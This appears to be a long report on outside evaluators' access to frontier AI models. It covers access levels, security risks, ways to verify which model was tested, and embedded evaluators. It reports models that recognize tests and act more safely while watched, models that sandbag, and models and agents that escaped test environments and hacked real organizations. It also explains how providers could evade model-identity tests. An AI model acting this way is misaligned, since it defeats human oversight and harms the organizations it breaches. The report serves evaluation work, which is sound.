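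Nobody knows the true figures for the middle column, and they depend on time and skill as well as access. With one to three weeks, evaluators usually cannot design new methods or rerun tests that went wrong, so Charnock and colleagues expect them to find only obvious problems. An expert team with a month at AL1 might well learn more than a hurried one with a week at AL3. But extra time can't replace every kind of access. For example, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It is very hard to find by sending inputs, because the evaluator would have to guess the trigger.

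Readers may not learn enough from the name of an access level. Charnock and colleagues place the unedited chain of thought in AL1, but a later framework from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, borrows their levels and places it in AL2. "Black-box" can also mean an ordinary account with every filter on. A useful report would state which safeguards were off, what the evaluator could read and how long the test lasted.

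### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. The table shows what five developers had provided by late 2025. Most of the information comes from the Future of Life Institute, which relied partly on the developers' own survey answers. The length of access for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

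| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Early snapshots | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Filters off, helpful-only version | Company must approve reports on pre-release tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters off | Company staff write the reports |
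| xAI, Grok-4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base version | Evaluators, after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Helpful-only or base version | Evaluators, freely after release |

The comparison found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it covered. xAI's answer conflicts with the finding by Charnock and colleagues that no company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. xAI may not have published its arrangements, but nobody can ask its evaluators because it did not name them. Google did not name its evaluators individually either.

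All the developers in the table except Anthropic reported switching off filters or supplying a version without safety training, so evaluators in the better evaluations of 2025 could do much more than a customer could. However, they seldom got much information about the model. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, which is roughly a list of the topics included and excluded. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR could not check those results.

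Some government bodies have received more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards, along with details such as the scores filters assigned and known weaknesses. With this information, testers can target the weakest points and spend less time rediscovering problems the companies already know about.

The timing of a test also affects which harms it can prevent. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 ended after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff, while xAI and Z.ai reported finishing theirs before that stage. A test that ends just before public release can still protect customers, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the model's use inside the company.

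Outside evaluators still had uneven access to models in 2026. In a forum discussion that summer, *Model access for third-parties*, a commenter noted that METR had publicly reported testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. Another wrote that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did not have access to Anthropic's Fable model without the filters that restrict AI research tasks. A METR employee said that always working under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure how well a model does AI research. These comments are informal, but an evaluator cannot measure an ability that a filter blocks.

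Participants also disagreed about whether evaluators should disclose special access. One argued that disclosure could attract hackers and lead other organizations to pester the developer for the same access. The security concern justifies hiding who has that access, but not which filters were on during a published test, since readers need to know the filter settings to interpret a failure.

### When a model recognizes the test

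The strongest recent argument for deeper access is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may therefore behave better. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing institute AVERI, reports that several leading models have speculated in their written reasoning about being tested. If a model can also deceive, it might appear harmless to evaluators and act differently once in use. Apollo is mainly concerned with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it.

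Apollo and OpenAI tested whether a model's reasoning about being evaluated affects its behaviour by editing the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, they inserted such remarks and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is fairly good evidence that the remarks reduce covert actions, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves and the two edits had opposite effects, as expected. But the experiment covered only one model, and an edit could also affect later behaviour for other reasons. An evaluator who could only send queries could not have run this experiment.

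Reading the chain of thought does not always reveal that a model has recognized a test. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 0.8% of cases, while internal signals suggested that the model recognized one in 6.5%. Another Anthropic method, which produces written explanations of internal signals, found signs of recognition 16% of the time, even though the model had never mentioned a test. The figures based on internal signals are less certain than the o3 results because no independent method can confirm what a signal means. In Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic also suppressed signals linked to recognizing tests, and certain kinds of bad behaviour increased somewhat.

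Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have at least the unedited chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and the model's activations. This combines parts of all three of Charnock and colleagues' levels. Apollo also argues that if a developer suppresses the model's ability to recognize tests in its own evaluations, outside evaluators should get an equivalent version unless the developer can show that they don't need it. The second request is hard to refuse because the developer has already built such a version and used it to reach its own conclusions.

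Apollo goes too far in its broader claim that evaluators must assume test recognition distorts every black-box result. A model that breaks into the practice network has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognized the test. A failure is weaker evidence about ability, because the model might have held back. Apollo's claim is strongest for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it obeys an instruction to leave a certain machine alone. Even in those tests, recognition could make the model behave worse than it otherwise would, because a model that thinks the network is a game might attack it more freely than it would attack a real company.

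Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize, for instance by building them from records of ordinary work. This is worth doing, but it becomes less reliable as models get better at noticing small signs of a test. Apollo works with the leading developers on pre-release tests and would benefit from the access it recommends. But much of its evidence comes from experiments by the developers themselves, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

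### The developers' case for limits

Developers mainly object that the access they give an evaluator may end up with someone else. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need and to prove beforehand that they can protect it. These conditions are reasonable for something as valuable as a model's weights. But evaluators often can't say in advance what they will need, just as the inspectors at Intas could not have asked in advance to see a particular truck. An agreement should therefore let evaluators request more if an early result looks suspicious.

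*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by RUSI, gives the most detailed account of the risks. Its matrix relates types of access to seven security risks, and to harmful use of a model as a possible outcome. The seven risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of how the developer built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. There are six types of access according to the summary, but the published matrix has eight rows.

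A rating is high if the access would be a primary means of causing the harm, and low if it would contribute only indirectly. These are some of the ratings for the three types of access that matter most to evaluators.

| Type of access | Theft | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
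| Changing its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Even queries carry some risk, because a competitor can use enough of a model's answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. But the high rating for bypassing safeguards overstates the danger of admitting evaluators, since any customer can try to bypass them after the model's release. The relevant measure is how much risk an evaluator adds.

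The matrix gives a high rating for theft when someone reads a model's internals, but it puts activations and weights in the same row. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, while an evaluator can study activations through software that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access. An attacker can still use activations and gradients (measures of how a small internal change would affect the output) to work out parts of a model, but this access gives evaluators most of what Apollo wants without handing over a copy.

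The risk of tampering can also be managed. If the evaluator fine-tunes an isolated copy and the developer deletes it afterwards, the changes never reach a customer. Hurel and colleagues recommend isolated fine-tuning, along with other controls such as hardware security keys, automatic expiry of credentials and a checklist for ending access. They assign each control to the developer or to both sides.

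Some of the controls that Hurel and colleagues suggest conflict with the evaluator's independence. To prevent theft, they suggest logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries, but a developer that reads the queries also learns the test. As a compromise, the developer could record only the time and volume of queries, while the evaluator keeps the content. The developer could still spot suspicious activity, such as a sudden burst of a million queries.

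The matrix records informed concerns about possible threats and does not measure how often they occur. It draws on three online workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative" and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. None of their main examples describes an evaluator stealing a closed model through access granted for a test. The closest is Meta's LLaMA, which appeared on a public file-sharing network after Meta distributed it to approved researchers in 2023. The leak is a good argument against sending out copies of a model but a weak one against API access, because those researchers had received the whole model.

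Google supported the project, and Hurel and colleagues state that the report's views are not necessarily Google's. There is little sign that Google's support pushed the conclusions towards secrecy, although a developer might welcome a long list of reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and want common standards that would make deeper access easier to grant.

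Besides managing security risks, developers need staff to set up access and answer questions, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms to reduce the work. They think developers could provide AL2 now and that it is unlikely to create significant security risks. That seems right for fine-tuning and log-probabilities, since developers have offered both to outsiders before.

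### Who controls the test environment

The practice network in the example may belong to the evaluator, the developer or a company that specializes in building such tests. Whoever runs it chooses the tasks, sees the results first and has to keep the model inside the network. A model that is good at breaking into computers can do real damage if the network has an unintended connection to the internet.

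On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

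PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the models were told to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. They got into the organizations' systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner that left the models with internet access, not to deliberate attempts by the models to escape. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company that was partly responsible for the setup.

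Anthropic found unauthorized access in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). The reviewed runs were those in which the model could have obtained internet access, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, so the figure is not a rate for all AI tests. The law firm also cautions that two companies' disclosures do not establish an industry pattern.

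Even rare incidents are a concern if nobody notices them. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the disclosure, and two of the affected organizations told Anthropic that they had not detected them. Anthropic could search for past incidents because it had the transcripts. If an outside evaluator had run the tests and the developer had kept no data, only the evaluator could have done that search. Evaluators who ask developers not to keep their data should therefore keep complete transcripts themselves and agree to search them when something goes wrong.

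Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations and strengthened the controls on them, according to Valverde. It also temporarily halted some training and made organizational changes, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Pausing was sensible because the fault had already affected outsiders. But if a developer stops outside tests and releases the model anyway, the pause becomes a restriction imposed by the developer, which should not then describe the model as independently tested for the danger those tests covered.

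Tighter rules may also tempt developers to run every test on their own systems. This could improve containment, but the developer would then see the tasks and could interfere with the results. The evaluator could instead write and score the test, with the agreement making one party responsible for isolating the network and requiring the other to check that it is isolated. Before each run, a program inside the network could try to contact an outside address, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. This would catch a connection left open by mistake, but it would not stop a model that breaks out partway through, as OpenAI's models did, so someone must also monitor the network's traffic during the run and have the authority to stop the run.

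## Proving which model was tested

A remote evaluator sees only the text that comes back. The developer could run a different model from the one it plans to release, or change models halfway through the test. Researchers call this model substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied it as a problem for paying customers. A company can save money by serving a smaller model, or a quantized one, which stores its weights less precisely. A busy service might also send some requests to another version without meaning to cheat. A developer under evaluation has a further motive, since a more cautious model is more likely to pass.

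In April 2025, a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 showed how people can attribute a test result to the wrong model even when the developer has labelled the one tested. Meta entered a version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by having people compare their answers and vote. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed it was the version Meta had released to the public, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. They noticed the difference when they tried the public version, which lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard entry.

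In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized its leaderboard entry to suit human preferences. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, updated its policies and said it would add the public version to the leaderboard. Several older models then outperformed the public version. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was openly critical of Meta by then, but his account fits what LMArena found.

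Because Meta had published the weights of the public version, LMArena could test that version too. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so they have to look for evidence of its identity in its answers or from the hardware that runs it.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A statistical identity test compares answers from a service with answers from a reference model, a copy that the auditor trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that needs only text. The auditor takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia, asks both the service and the reference to continue them, and collects about ten continuations of each passage from both. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every pair of continuations of the same passage, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token. This count is the pair's similarity,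 and the test combines three averages of it:

distance = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two reference continuations match at 12 positions on average, two continuations from the service match at 14, and a reference continuation and a service continuation match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the same model had generated both sets, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

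To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ. With this threshold, the auditor will wrongly flag an honest service about 5% of the time.

In simulations, the test's median power was 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration, such as quantization, about three times in four. It always detected swaps between models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it detected about 75%. It also detected a small amount of further training more than half the time, which is useful to an evaluator testing an early snapshot that the developer might keep training.

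Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11 of them, for less than $1 per audit. False alarms alone would explain only one or two of the flags. But a flag doesn't establish fraud, because the provider may have implemented the model incorrectly. Some services' answers were further from the reference than a completely different model's would have been.

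### Finding a reference the provider doesn't control

For Llama, the auditor can use Meta's published weights as the reference. For closed models, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the developer's official service as the reference for unofficial services that claimed to offer the same models. The answers from one unofficial service's "GPT-5" differed statistically from the official model's.

Before release, an evaluator who doubts the developer has no independent reference to compare the model against. The evaluator can still ask the same questions on the first and last days of testing and compare the answers, which could reveal a change of model during the test. After release, the evaluator could repeat the questions through an ordinary customer account. This is a good check for a later substitution, but the released product may have filters or hidden instructions that change its answers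 even if the model is the same.

### Evasion and false alarms

A provider can evade the test by substituting only some of the answers. If a share *s* of the answers comes from the substitute model, the expected distance falls to *s*² times its full value, because the distance is a squared quantity. Substituting 20% of the answers therefore reduces the expected distance to 4% of its full value, from 6 to 0.24 in the example above.

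Experiments by Cai and colleagues fit this calculation. When a quantized model wrote a fifth of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so the test was useless. On smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even when the quantized version wrote every answer. These results are much worse than the median power in Gao and colleagues' simulations, so an auditor should measure the test's power on the model in question before relying on the test.

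A provider could also substitute another model for only some answers. Cai and colleagues warn that it could recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A developer under evaluation could similarly use the genuine model to continue Wikipedia passages and a more cautious one to answer requests for help with hacking. The evaluator should therefore include the safety test's prompts in the identity test.

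Tests can also flag honest providers. Cai and colleagues ran two models with random sampling switched off and compared the output with that of commercial services running the same models. Across 100 queries, the outputs never matched exactly. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often a newer text-only test flagged different kinds of change. In the table, "temperature" is the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are.

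| Change to the service | How often the test flagged it |
|---|---|
| Small change in temperature | 8% |
| Large increase in temperature | 30% |
| Temperature set to zero | 60% |
| Same model, more or less reasoning effort | 61% |
| Different base model | 78% |

The test handles small temperature changes well. But it flags a change in reasoning effort almost as often as a different model, so an alarm is weak evidence of substitution unless the auditor knows that the effort setting stayed the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues more generally that comparing a service with a single reference set-up confuses legitimate choices with substitution. An evaluator can avoid some of this confusion by agreeing the settings with the developer in advance.

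Log-probabilities, which an evaluator with AL2 access can see, are a stronger signal because they respond to small changes in the weights. But they also vary slightly between types of hardware and software, and checking them requires a copy of the model to compare with. For a closed model, usually only the developer has one.

### Attestation from start to finish

An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software the hardware is running. The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields a computation from the machine's owner. According to an Anthropic paper on running models confidentially, even the operating system can't read the environment's memory, and the usual tools for monitoring or altering a running program are disabled inside it.

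The procedure relies on hashes, the cryptographic fingerprints that reveal any change to a file. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to use hashes to tie a test result to a model:

1. The protected environment starts up, hashes its own software and signs the hash with a key that cannot leave the chip.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect.
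3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test code and questions. The environment decrypts and hashes them.
4. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
6. Anyone can check the signature later and compare the model's hash with that of another copy.

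The evaluator never receives the weights and the developer never sees the questions.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. If the source code is public and every rebuild produces an identical file, an outsider can rebuild the software and compare hashes. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that without such reproducible builds, an evaluator can tell that the environment is running some fixed software but not which software. Everyone must also trust the chip's manufacturer, whose certificates show that the signature came from a genuine chip.

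### Prototypes and their costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their protected environment had limited memory and no GPU, the chip that usually runs AI models, so they used a heavily quantized version, which stores the parameters at much lower precision. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version on a GPU, though the GPU version could also take in more text at once.

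One proposal is that the environment could also attest the quantization, so that people would accept a result for the compressed model as an approximation for the full one. That would prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the compressed model might fail a task that the full model can do.

The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as a comparable processor without protection and about 48 times as much as an ordinary GPU. The paper's summary gives the GPU figure as 21.7 times, but by the paper's own prices, that is the ratio between the unprotected processor and the GPU.

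Some newer GPUs have a protected mode, which takes much less computation. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial of it by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Tlaie works. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, and recorded its activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform, so it has an interest in the result. Figures hosted by Phala, another vendor, suggest that the protected mode's relative slowdown is growing as GPUs get faster, because the protected link for moving data does not speed up with them.

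| Source | Model and hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, quantized, no GPU | 2.2 times the price |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one H100 GPU | 3% less output with 64 requests at once, 15% less with one |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, eight H200 GPUs | 7% slower normally, 33% slower when recording activations |
| Phala | Various models, B300 GPU | 13% to 25% slower |

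Recording activations takes longer because the software has to send the GPU its instructions one at a time instead of replaying a stored sequence, and each message crosses an encrypted link. Even so, an evaluation that takes a third longer to run is practical. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now that the parties have to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code.

### The Gemini pilot

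In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a closed model in a protected environment. The auditing institute AVERI used safety prompts that no model had ever processed, which came from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. Google loaded the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the test ran on a protected GPU in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses.

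In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours. The Gemini pilot was an advance because both sides had something to protect.

The pilot gives much stronger evidence that both sides can keep their secrets than that an evaluator can confirm which model it tested. Trask and colleagues, some of whom work at Google and AVERI, acknowledge the weaknesses. They had planned to let each side hide parts of its code if those parts called only approved functions that could not send data out. But Google's software for running Gemini included proprietary components that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. The software builds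 were also not reproducible, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

These weaknesses matter because Google was both the cloud provider and the inspected party. Trask and colleagues argue that an outsider can trust a protected environment if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude. They describe no check that the weights Google loaded were the ones it uses to serve Gemini's customers. The evidence would have been stronger if the test had run on another company's cloud and that company or the evaluator had verified the attestation.

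*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a design presented at the machine learning conference ICML, would also let evaluators study a closed model's internal computations. It combines protected hardware, a standard interface that reveals useful signals but not the raw weights, and controls on what data can leave. According to its abstract, the hardware is ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface. Pour Demain's trial recorded a large model's activations inside a protected environment, which suggests that the basic idea is workable. The trial did not test whether an evaluator could use those recordings to reconstruct a developer's secrets.

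### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights or relying on a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without disclosing them, much as a hash does. Running a model consists of a very long series of simple calculations. The developer's software turns these into equations that all hold only if every step was correct, then produces a short proof that they do. The proof method spreads the effect of any wrong step so widely that the evaluator can detect it by checking a few random points. A developer that had used a different model would have almost no chance of passing.

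A developer could use the same technique to prove the model's score. For example, it could prove that the committed model got 62 of 100 questions right, and a reader could check the proof without seeing the model.

The main drawback is slowness. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower, and Cai and colleagues say the overhead is substantial for large language models. If proving took 1,000 times as long as running the model, a ten-hour test would take more than a year on the same hardware.

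An evaluator could reduce this work by asking for proofs of only a few answers. The developer would commit to the weights and deliver every answer before the evaluator chose which ones to check at random, as an inspector might choose batch records. If a substitute model had written 20% of the answers, 14 random draws would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, and the developer could not produce a valid proof for it. When Cai and colleagues tested the text comparison with the same share of substitutes, it detected them only 5% of the time. However, the developer would have to agree to the procedure and keep a record of the random choices behind each answer, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

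### What a valid proof leaves open

Statistical tests, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs cannot show that the safety test was any good. A signed score on fifty easy questions is authentic but is weak evidence of safety. A model that recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms can do so just as well inside a protected environment, and the attestation will accurately record the misleading result.

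A valid attestation also doesn't show that the developer has released the model it submitted. Attestation lets auditors confirm the hash of the weights they are testing. McCann-Sayles and Verma say it lets auditors know they are testing "the correct weights", but that is true only if the released model has the same hash. In the Llama case, if Meta had published a hash for the leaderboard entry, anyone could have hashed the public download and seen that it was a different file. With a closed model, customers need the service itself to run in a protected environment and give them an attestation.

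Microsoft offers such a service, with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Including the system prompt is sensible because the same weights can behave quite differently under different instructions. A developer could still run another copy for its own staff without any attestation.

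A hash doesn't show how much a model has changed. Fixing a minor bug and retraining the model for cyberattacks both produce a new hash, so a rule that every new hash needs a new evaluation would apply to every update. Developers update models often, so this rule is practical only if the evaluator has a short set of tests to repeat each time and clear criteria for when to repeat the full evaluation.

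The hardware is a further weakness if it belongs to the inspected party. Researchers have published attacks on trusted execution environments, including some that require physical access to the machine. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using a neutral data centre or putting seals on the machine, though neither would satisfy a state that distrusts the country where the chips were made. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. But each additional system is another place where the weights or questions could leak, so a developer may reasonably refuse.

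Attestation could also supply the reference answers that statistical tests of closed models lack. While the model is in the protected environment, the evaluator could ask it a few hundred extra questions and keep the answers. After the release, the evaluator could put the same questions to the public service, without needing the developer's permission, and compare the answers. This would probably catch a completely different model, but it would not catch a developer that substituted only a few answers, and the service's filters could still cause false alarms.

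## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Attestation can show evaluators which model they tested, but not how the company trained it or what its own staff used it for. Embedded evaluators, outsiders to whom an AI company gives access close to an employee's, can try to find out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let embedded evaluators in, and by late November both had announced agreements, on quite different terms.

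### What an evaluator can see from inside

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make in order to continue safely. All four concern subversion, in which a model works against its developer's methods for aligning or controlling it or its successors.

| Claim | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, rewards and early versions of the model |
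| Strong tests do not bring it out | The model itself, with safeguards off |
| The model never attempted it inside the company | Logs of internal use and incident files |
| The company would notice the reasoning behind it | The monitoring systems and the model's written reasoning |

A remote connection to the model mainly helps an evaluator check the claim about tests. To check the claim about training, the evaluator needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. If one checkpoint never tries to disable a monitor and the next one sometimes does, the evaluator can look up what the developer rewarded between the two.

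Training records can also change how evaluators interpret a test result. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave the example of tests that check whether a model resists being shut down. Only someone with the training data can tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on these tests. A model that allows shutdown in 100 out of 100 tests is less reassuring if it was trained on hundreds of nearly identical exercises.

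To check the claim about internal use, the evaluator needs logs of the sessions that the company's monitors flagged and a random sample of those that nobody flagged. A company may offer the flagged sessions, but the evaluator can't use those to find what the monitors missed.

Interviews help evaluators learn which records to ask for. Employees "help you find your blind spots", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

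### Do tests of the final version come too late?

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

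The first two reasons are strong, and testing the final version more thoroughly would not address either of them. Apollo is also right that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have caught it. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe such evaluators could have. But OpenAI's own staff already had full access and did not prevent the attack, so outsiders would have needed some other advantage, such as different expertise or more freedom to raise an alarm.

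Apollo Research argues for outside review of training runs, but acknowledges that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider can feasibly learn. It says that detecting scheming takes skills that developers don't need for building products, so a specialist team could develop those skills and work for several companies. This would be worthwhile only if such reviews became normal.

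Outside access to early versions is not entirely new, as OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The larger change is access to the records of how one checkpoint became the next. Early tests do not replace a test of the final version. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

### How much of the work requires being in the building

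Very little of this evidence exists only in the company's offices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the non-profit METR has six employees at Anthropic with office space and company hardware. They use that hardware to access internal systems, as Anthropic's risk assessment staff do. Anthropic could technically give them the same access in another city.

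Security is the main reason AI companies bring outside evaluators on site. Between 21 July and 11 August, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring agents. The two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

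Other deep reviews depend less on location. For a November report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models, METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data that the company provided and interviewed employees. Both tasks could be done over a secure connection. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says some investigations need sustained on-site work with sensitive systems, while others involve evaluating released models or reviewing public documents.

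Working on site still lets evaluators have chance conversations with staff, if the company allows them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. At OpenAI, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches its team but is not on an approved list, so working on site is less useful to an evaluator there than at Anthropic.

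Evaluators also find it harder to keep their test questions secret when they work on a company's machines. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats this secrecy as a condition of effective testing.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its voluntary arrangements on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced its own, also voluntary, on 16 November. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and Faculty (the AI business of the consultancy Accenture). OpenAI chose METR, Apollo, Transluce (a research organization) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings).

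| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to an employee's | No company veto, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
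| Apollo at OpenAI | The four claims about subversion | Agreed models, periods and staff, for four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | With redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | What the task needs | With redactions |
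| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal signals during training | What the task needs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another test of the monitoring system.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic has the broadest terms. The company withholds only customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from the team. It fears that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. But it says it generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An evaluator may need them, for example, to judge whether a company can still read its model's reasoning.

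Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier, including SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review.

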